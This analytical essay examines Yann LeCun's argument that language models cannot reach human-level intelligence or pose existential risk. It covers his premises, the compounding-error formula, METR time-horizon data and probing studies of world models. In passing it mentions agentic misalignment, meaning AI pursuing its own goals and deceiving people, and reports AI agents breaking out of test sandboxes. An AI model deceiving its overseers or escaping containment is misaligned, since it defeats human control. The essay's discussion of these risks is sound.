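# Yann LeCun's argument that language models cannot become dangerously intelligent

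## What LeCun claims and how the steps connect

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who argues that large language models, the technology behind assistants like ChatGPT, cannot reach human-level intelligence and therefore do not threaten humanity's existence. He expects other kinds of AI to replace them and become far more capable, and argues that engineers can design those later systems to be safe. His standing in the field gives the argument much of its influence. He developed the convolutional neural network, which much of modern computer vision uses, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

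LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and became its chief AI scientist. He announced his departure in November 2025, when Meta was turning towards closed and competitive work on language models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company that builds the alternative he recommends. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, lists both posts. The move reversed his commercial interest, since he defended the release of language models at Meta and is now selling a replacement for them, but his argument has stayed much the same.

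### How a language model works

LeCun's target is the autoregressive language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). To train one, developers take existing text, hide a word and have a neural network predict it. An autoregressive network can look only at what stands to the left of the gap, so its whole task is to guess what comes next. LeCun went through the procedure in a long interview of March 2024, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The network can never be certain of the next token, so it gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, these probabilities multiply:

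p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the training text as probable as possible. To write an answer, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer ends.

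After this training, a network only continues the text it receives. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. People rate its answers, and the developers adjust its parameters so that it gives more answers like the ones rated highly. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, an automatic check can replace the human rater.

LeCun objects to how a language model writes as much as to how it learns. He told Fridman that people mostly decide what they want to express before they choose the words, and that the thinking behind a mathematical idea is about the same in French as in English. He says a language model answers the way a distracted person answers an easy question, by retrieving something without stopping to think. He adds that errors compound as the model generates more tokens, though he has never denied that language models are useful.

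### The argument in steps

LeCun gives the argument in pieces, spread over interviews and lectures. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Intelligence of the human kind requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.
2. Autoregressive language models have none of these, or have them only in a primitive form, and making the models larger will not supply them.
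3. Therefore autoregressive language models cannot reach human-level intelligence (the capability premise).
4. Only systems near or above human-level intelligence, able to plan autonomously, could cause a catastrophe (the danger premise).
5. Therefore language models pose no existential threat.
6. Systems of a different architecture will eventually reach human-level intelligence and pass it.
7. Those systems will be safe, because their objectives and guardrails are built in (the design premise).
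8. Therefore AI poses no existential threat, now or later.

The idea of a world model connects the first two steps. LeCun defines a world model as a component that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions on it and comparing the predicted results before acting. Persistent memory is information that a system keeps after the current session ends.

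The conclusion about language models, step 5, depends on both the capability premise and the danger premise. Proving that a language model will always fall short of a human would not show that it can't cause catastrophic harm unless such harm requires roughly human-level intelligence, and many dangerous things have no intelligence at all. The conclusion about AI in general, step 8, also needs the design premise, because the capability premise can't show that later systems are safe. LeCun concedes in step 6 that those systems will arrive and will be as capable as anyone fears.

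LeCun also needs the capability premise because his design premise does not cover language models. When Fridman asked him about worries about AI catastrophe, LeCun raised the objection that language models are not controllable, and agreed with it. His remedy was objective-driven AI, a different kind of machine that produces its answers by optimising a stated objective, which can include guardrails. In a talk in Paris, part of which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and gave language models as the example of fine-tuning. If the capability premise is false and language models do reach human level, then on LeCun's own account the world would have very capable systems that nobody can properly control. He has not kept strictly to this view. In Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news report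 by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they give no dangerous answers.

Some of his reassurances do not depend on architecture. He expects progress to be gradual, passing through machines about as clever as a cat or a parrot, with engineers correcting the guardrails as they go. He holds that evolution gave social species the wish to dominate, so a machine would have it only if somebody put it there. His usual example of intelligence without that wish is the orangutan, which lives mostly alone. If one system does go wrong, he expects well-behaved systems to stop it. These claims support the design premise. If they are sound, part of his case would hold even if the capability premise were wrong and language models reached human level.

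### The debate with Adam Brown

LeCun connected most of these steps in a public debate in December 2025 with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* describes the event, which was part of a series that brings two scientists together to discuss an unsolved question. Janna Levin, the organisation's director of sciences, chaired it.

Adam Brown defended language models by comparing their training to evolution. Natural selection follows a simple rule, to leave more offspring, and after enough repetitions it has produced minds. Brown argued that training a model to reduce its error in predicting the next token might do the same. He pointed out that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers who look inside the networks find pathways for arithmetic that nobody programmed. He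 saw no sign of a limit to their abilities. LeCun answered that prediction over a finite list of tokens works for language but not for the physical world, where the possible futures are endless and nobody knows how to represent a distribution over them.

Brown raised what researchers call agentic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and deceives people to reach them. LeCun thought such scenarios were exaggerated. According to The Decoder's summary of his reply, AI systems are dangerous only if they become autonomous, and language models do not currently pose an existential threat because they cannot truly plan. For smarter future systems, he proposed hard-coded goals and guardrails, comparable to the social inhibitions that evolution has given people.

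That is a reporter's paraphrase, but LeCun had made the same connection in his own words almost two years earlier. He told TIME in January 2024 that language models are not a path towards human-level intelligence, that current systems are "really not that smart", and that the fear behind calls to regulate them is mistaken. But he said that "future systems are a different story", and for those he proposed safety guardrails and using good AI to hold bad AI in check.

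LeCun's danger premise has two parts, autonomy and intelligence, and he emphasizes them at different times. Arguing against Adam Brown, he said language models are not dangerous because they lack autonomy, the capacity to plan and act alone. He told TIME that they lack the necessary intelligence, and he made the same point in Seoul, where he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The difference matters because developers can give a system a good deal of autonomy without making it more intelligent.

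### How the wording has changed

LeCun's technical argument is older than his polemic. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he mostly describes a design for a machine with a world model, a planner and a hardwired cost module, and he argues that enlarging language models will not be enough. His combative phrases came after warnings about extinction had become front-page news. In June 2023, he was calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

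In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to endanger humanity. He answered, "that's complete B.S.," according to TechSpot. In the same interview, he said language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning, and an understanding of the physical world, and that they are less intelligent than a house cat.

LeCun has since used almost the same words to dismiss a different claim. In December 2025, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he applied them to the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models on more data, with more human instruction and new variants of reinforcement learning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) records him applying the phrase in April 2026 to the bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human level.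 His target had therefore shifted from the threat in 2024 to the capability from late 2025. His view of the threat has not softened, as Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) shows. But the recent lectures give only his premise about capability, and a listener would also need his premise about danger to be reassured.

In the university lecture, LeCun also said that almost none of the AI agents now in fashion can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". This fits badly with the older argument, as reconstructed above, in which language models are harmless because they lack the world model needed to make such predictions. The two are consistent if he means ordinary accidents, well short of catastrophe, and he would probably say that he does. When AI agents broke out of their test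 environments later in 2026, he blamed leaky sandboxes, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What he does not claim

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in all domains, including science, and he has said elsewhere that they will eventually surpass us. The title of his October 2024 lecture at Columbia University described machines that can learn, remember, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). His disagreement with people who warn of catastrophe is therefore partly about timing. In March 2024 he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. In April 2026 he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path.

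LeCun accepts that AI can be dangerous. He told TIME there are "millions of ways to build AI that would be bad, dangerous, useless". He expects that guardrails will sometimes be wrong, that systems will then do unexpected things, and that engineers will have to correct them, much as they spent decades making jet engines reliable. He does not expect a mathematical proof of safety. He thinks the greatest danger is political, because a few companies with proprietary systems could come to control what everyone reads and hears.

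LeCun is also credited with putting the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.01% and saying that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. The figure traces back to an April 2024 news article. LeCun does not state the number himself in any known interview, lecture or paper, so it is weak evidence of what he believes. His own statements about the risk are emphatic but contain no numbers.

### Three readings of "cannot become dangerous"

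LeCun's claim that language models cannot become dangerous could apply to today's models, to any language model however large it grows and however long developers train it, or to any system that combines a language model with search procedures, tools, memory stores or other networks. He switches between these meanings, and different evidence would refute each one.

When LeCun describes the limits of today's models, he is usually careful to say that he means current ones. He said "current systems" to TIME, and The Decoder's summary of the debate uses "currently". This is the easiest version of his claim to defend, but it has to be checked again with every new model. His own description of current models has already changed. In January 2024 he said that they cannot invent new things and only regurgitate public data. By October 2026, in Seoul, he was making an exception for mathematics and software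 development. That is a large exception, because AI agents do most of their work in software.

LeCun's most forceful claim is about scale. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Language Log, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The word "just" leaves open the possibility that scaling could work when combined with other methods. He left fewer such possibilities open in the December 2025 podcast, where he also dismissed the extra training methods that developers had come to rely on.

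He has never clearly made the broadest claim, and he excluded it when he told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search. Some systems have the model produce many candidate answers and a second network rate them and pick the best, and he said these "are no longer pure LLMs". The restriction protects the capability premise from counterexamples, since any system that turns out to plan well can count as something other than a pure language model. But it also means that step 5 doesn't apply to these systems. The design premise doesn't cover them either, because a language model with a search procedure attached is not an objective-driven system with fixed guardrails. That leaves only LeCun's judgement, which he also gave Manyika, that their search is "very primitive" and ought to run over abstract representations instead of tokens, and experiments can measure how well they actually plan.

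## The claim that errors compound with every token

Since 2023, LeCun has used a single slide in lectures to present his most mathematical argument for the capability premise. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he drew a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. An answer is one path down the tree, and each token is a choice of branch. LeCun uses e for the probability that any one token takes the path out of the correct tree.

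The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If it does, the second stays inside with the same probability, so both stay inside with probability (1 − e)². For an answer of n tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. On the slide, LeCun concluded from the formula that autoregressive language models "are doomed", that nobody can make them factual, non-toxic or controllable, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

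The half-life, the length at which half of all answers are still correct, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e.

| Error rate per token | Half-life | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At an error rate of 1%, a model would almost never finish a page without a mistake.

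The table also supports a case for language models, because cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a model give answers about ten times as long with the same chance of getting them right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for length. The longest answer that a model gets right with probability s is ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

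Even if all the assumptions behind it hold, the formula sets a maximum length only if e cannot fall below some value above zero. LeCun's slide gives neither a value for e nor a reason why training should stop reducing it.

### What the formula assumes

The machine-learning researcher Brando Miranda writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has acknowledged the assumption of independence. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 have the same formula with the added words "assuming independence of errors".

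The assumption of no recovery is built into the drawing, because a language model never deletes a token and a path that has left the correct tree can't get back in. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model adding 187 and 235 writes 412, notices that it forgot to carry a one, and writes 422. If only flawless texts are correct, the model failed as soon as it wrote 412. But if every text that ends in the right sum is correct, which is all the user wanted, the model never left the tree, and e covers only the mistakes that the model fails to repair. Those are rarer than mistakes in general, but the rate at which a model writes wrong tokens isn't enough to work out how much rarer.

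In a long task, the two rates must be far apart. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a job and succeeds half the time, the formula implies an e of about seven in a million. The drafts and dead ends such agents produce along the way suggest a much higher rate of error.

Dropping the assumption of no recovery changes the mathematics completely. Miranda suggests a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step a model that is on track slips with probability e, and a model that is off track recovers with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

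xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)·xₜ + r·(1 − xₜ)

Setting xₜ₊₁ equal to xₜ gives the long-run value, x = r/(e + r). For e = 1% and r = 20%, that is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. If the model starts on track, x falls to about this level within a couple of dozen steps and stays there, however long the answer is. If r = 0, the chain reduces to LeCun's formula and x goes to zero.

Only the ratio of r to e matters in the long run. If r equals e, the model is on track half the time, and if r is a tenth of e, about 9% of the time. The 20% in the example is an illustration, since Miranda proposes fitting the chain to real success rates but reports no results. Recovery can come from a chain of thought in which the model rechecks its work, or from an outside check such as a compiler, a test or a program that verifies proofs. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker,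 whereas LeCun compares language models with a different architecture. For some actions r is zero, such as when an agent makes a payment that can't be reversed.

### The stronger version, about imitation

Some of LeCun's defenders rely on an argument that doesn't assume a constant error rate. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes it from a commenter called Razied. A language model is trained on text that people wrote, but as it generates an answer, more and more of its input is text it produced itself. Razied's example is a chess commentary in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so nothing in the training text shows how to continue from it. The model continues as if the queen were gone, and its moves soon make no sense. Researchers who train machines to imitate an expert know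 this problem well, because the expert's examples rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

In the discussion under the post, a defender of the argument reasoned that if a model's distribution differs from that of human text, the probability of its output, measured by the human distribution, shrinks relative to that of real human text by a factor of about exp(−nτ) over n tokens, where τ measures the mismatch per token. The post's author accepted the derivation but rejected the conclusion, because a text can be very improbable as a sample of human writing and still be coherent and true, and its usefulness depends on whether each step makes sense given the ones before it. Another commenter pointed out that models which reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

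I find the imitation argument much better than the formula as a description of the early models, which did little except imitate.

 

Razied thought that solving the problem would require an enormous dataset of model mistakes and their corrections, which nobody would ever assemble. Reinforcement learning has since provided something similar, because it trains a model on its own attempts, including the mistakes, and rewards it for the final result.

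### What the experiments found

On his slide, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on compositional tasks, such as long multiplication, in which each result feeds into the next. Miranda writes in *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) that the paper found performance collapses with the depth of composition, not the raw number of tokens. This finding supports LeCun's worry about long chains of dependent steps, but not a formula that counts tokens. It also comes from models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length.

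Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence for LeCun. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake is a failure to carry out known steps. Without a chain of thought, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

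The error rate was evidently rising. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a chosen share of wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect over 100 turns when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy still fell when many were wrong. LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models because it assumes that an error doesn't make the next one more likely.

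The result was different for reasoning models. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make models try to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in the same way, and the models work out each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Telling an ordinary model to check itself did not fully fix the problem.

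The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than about six. With one, GPT-5 managed 2,176, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one step in 10,000. Addition is an unusually forgiving test because a model can add numbers in any order. The researchers regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

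Agents that act in an environment have a related weakness. An agent may issue a command to open a door, wrongly assume that the door is now open, and plan its next moves accordingly. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies how such false beliefs persist, and treats the product of independent error rates as a reference point, not a general bound. Adding a small, explicitly trained world model to check the agent's predictions raised success from 66.8% to 83.8%. LeCun could fairly cite this in support of his approach, although a world model that predicts many steps ahead, JEPA included, can compound its errors too. The agents were also simulations, calibrated on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

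### The formula against long tasks

The research organisation METR has measured how AI agents perform on longer and more realistic tasks. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the best model had a horizon of just under an hour and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

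Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that the data looked like radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Ord's model is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took the model's fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a constant failure rate would put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they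 actually succeeded on more than 20%.

If the rate is constant, the horizon at any other success rate p is T₅₀ · ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should then be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 1.45% of it. METR publishes 80% horizons, so the first of these predictions can be checked. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as tdo (2025) quoted them in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

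| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The prediction was close for the oldest model and more than four times too long for the newest. Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst fitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over time. The rate fell for every model as the task went on, but it fell faster for humans, so Ord still sees an important gap between people and machines.

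The failure rate can fall even if agents don't repair their mistakes. When easy tasks are mixed with hard ones, the hard ones cause most of the early failures. METR's account of GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that this is part of the explanation. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips accumulated at the same rate on every task, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Much of the failure comes from particular tasks that the model can't do, which LeCun's formula doesn't account for.

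### What a 27-hour horizon means

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Under Ord's original model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. Measured ratios suggest a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which would give 5.4 hours, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 would give about two hours. The 99% estimate drops from 23 minutes to less than a minute and a half with the falling failure rate that Ord now prefers. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them because measuring them would take many more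 tasks, most of them very short.

The 50% figures are uncertain as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That estimate came from METR's older tasks, nearly all of which the best models could already do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so the rate of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves.

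Performance on tidy, automatically scored tasks also overstates what the models can do in an ordinary job. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

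LeCun is therefore right that language models have a serious reliability problem. On either of Ord's curves, someone who needs a model with a 27-hour time horizon to succeed 99 times out of 100 can trust it only with tasks of less than half an hour. But this problem doesn't set a fixed limit on what language models can do. Under Ord's original model, the chance of failure per minute of human work has fallen from about 1.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.04% at a 27-hour horizon, even though the models still write one token after another. The trend could slow down, and *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that several growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. If it does slow down, something will have to be keeping the error rate from falling, and LeCun's best explanation is his claim that language models have no model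 of the world against which to check what they write.

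## Whether language models build internal world models

LeCun concludes that language models don't have a world model because nobody builds one into them. But a network that keeps track of what a text describes will predict the next word better than one that doesn't, so training could produce a world model anyway. Researchers have looked for world models inside these networks for several years.

Whether researchers find a world model in a language model depends partly on how they define one. For LeCun, a world model has to predict the results of actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *World Models* and found definitions ranging from a learned function that does this to a general simulator that can answer what-if questions. They share LeCun's low opinion of language models as world models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network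 to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state of some domain in a form that a simple function can read, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Most of the experiments test this weaker property. A network that has it contains some model of the world, though perhaps not one that could support planning.

### What would count as evidence

Correct output alone does not show that a network has an internal model of the world. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Researchers can get better evidence by decoding the state of the world from the network's internal numbers, and by changing those numbers to see whether the output changes to match. They can also test the network in situations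 unlike its training, where memorised patterns should fail.

Decoding relies on a tool called a probe. Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the true state of the world, record the activations, and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the state from them. They then test the probe on new inputs. The simplest kind is linear:

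predicted state = W · a

Here a is the list of activations and W is a table of weights that the researchers fit to the examples. A linear probe can compute very little, so when it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation. For comparison, researchers also probe an untrained network, because even random parameters preserve some information about the input.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. An engineer could work out the temperature from the length of a steel bridge, but the bridge doesn't use that information. The information may also have been just as easy to read from the raw input, so Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if the same kind of probe can't read it there. Even a high score can be misleading. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models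 and exceeds human performance*, recount that a 2021 study decoded the states of objects in short texts, but a later analysis found that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases.

### A network that learned the Othello board

The best-known positive result comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not describe the board, the two colours or the rules.

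After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using probes that classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7%, but on the untrained network it stayed above 25%.

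In the most important step, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. On another 1,000 boards, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. No legal game can reach these boards, so memorised games can't explain that result.

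In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a given disc changes with every turn. When they relabelled the squares this way, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. They could also flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a single vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position.

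Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so shortcuts may work well. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these positions, which suggests that it uses the board and the shortcuts together.

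### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT was trained on game moves rather than text, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in Llama 2, a family of language models Meta released that year. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from them. They also trained probes to predict dates, using historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

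They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It was only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of them obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

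A probe could score well even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn the countries' coordinates itself. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. The share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, but guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

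They also tested, on a much smaller scale, whether a model uses these representations. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed.

Li and colleagues also noted in their 2025 paper on definitions that simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of some geography, so a language model may inherit its map from the text instead of working it out. This matters for their definition, but it does little to support LeCun's argument, because a model that inherits a map from its training text still has one. His stronger reply is that a map of where cities are contains no information about what happens when somebody acts, and Gurnee and Tegmark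 agree that they found only an ingredient of a causal world model.

### Following objects through a story

Keeping a world model up to date is harder than storing a fixed map. Drożdż and Heilbron tested people and language models on this with short stories in which characters move up to four objects between four locations. At the end, the reader has to say where one of the objects is. People were right 75% of the time when answering in their own words and 79% of the time on multiple choice, and they did worse as the stories became more complicated. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024, were nearly always right at every level of difficulty. A model with only 410 million parameters was about as accurate as the people.

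Models did about as well when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words or with things that made no sense in the scene, so they can't have relied on knowing where such objects usually belong. But the comparison with people favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, while the whole story stays in a model's input. The researchers also measured only answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the models found them.

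The evidence is less favourable on harder tasks. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) tested language models in FLUX, an environment that has rules written in ordinary language and requires many steps of reasoning. The models attempted invalid actions and lost track of the environment's state. The study also compared them with reinforcement learning agents, but those agents worked directly with the state, while the language models had to reconstruct it from text.

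### Good routes from an incoherent map

The strongest evidence against internal world models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studied a network that gave excellent directions around Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues first criticized earlier tests, which checked whether a network's next step was legal. In their example, Connect Four is played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

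They proposed a stricter test. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after both. For example, two taxi routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same remaining turns. The researchers sampled up to 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. They counted even one disagreement as a failure.

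Researchers used the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides to generate turn-by-turn directions through a street network of 4,580 intersections, then trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly varied traffic, and a third on random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, so by the older tests it had learned the map.

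But it passed the stricter test only 10% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and inserted errors at the rate the network made them. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

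"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests a navigation model on detours by replacing some of its turns with other legal ones. It does the same with moves in two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Training data | Passed the same-state test | Valid routes or games without detours | Detours at 1% of steps | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
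| Taxi, varied traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

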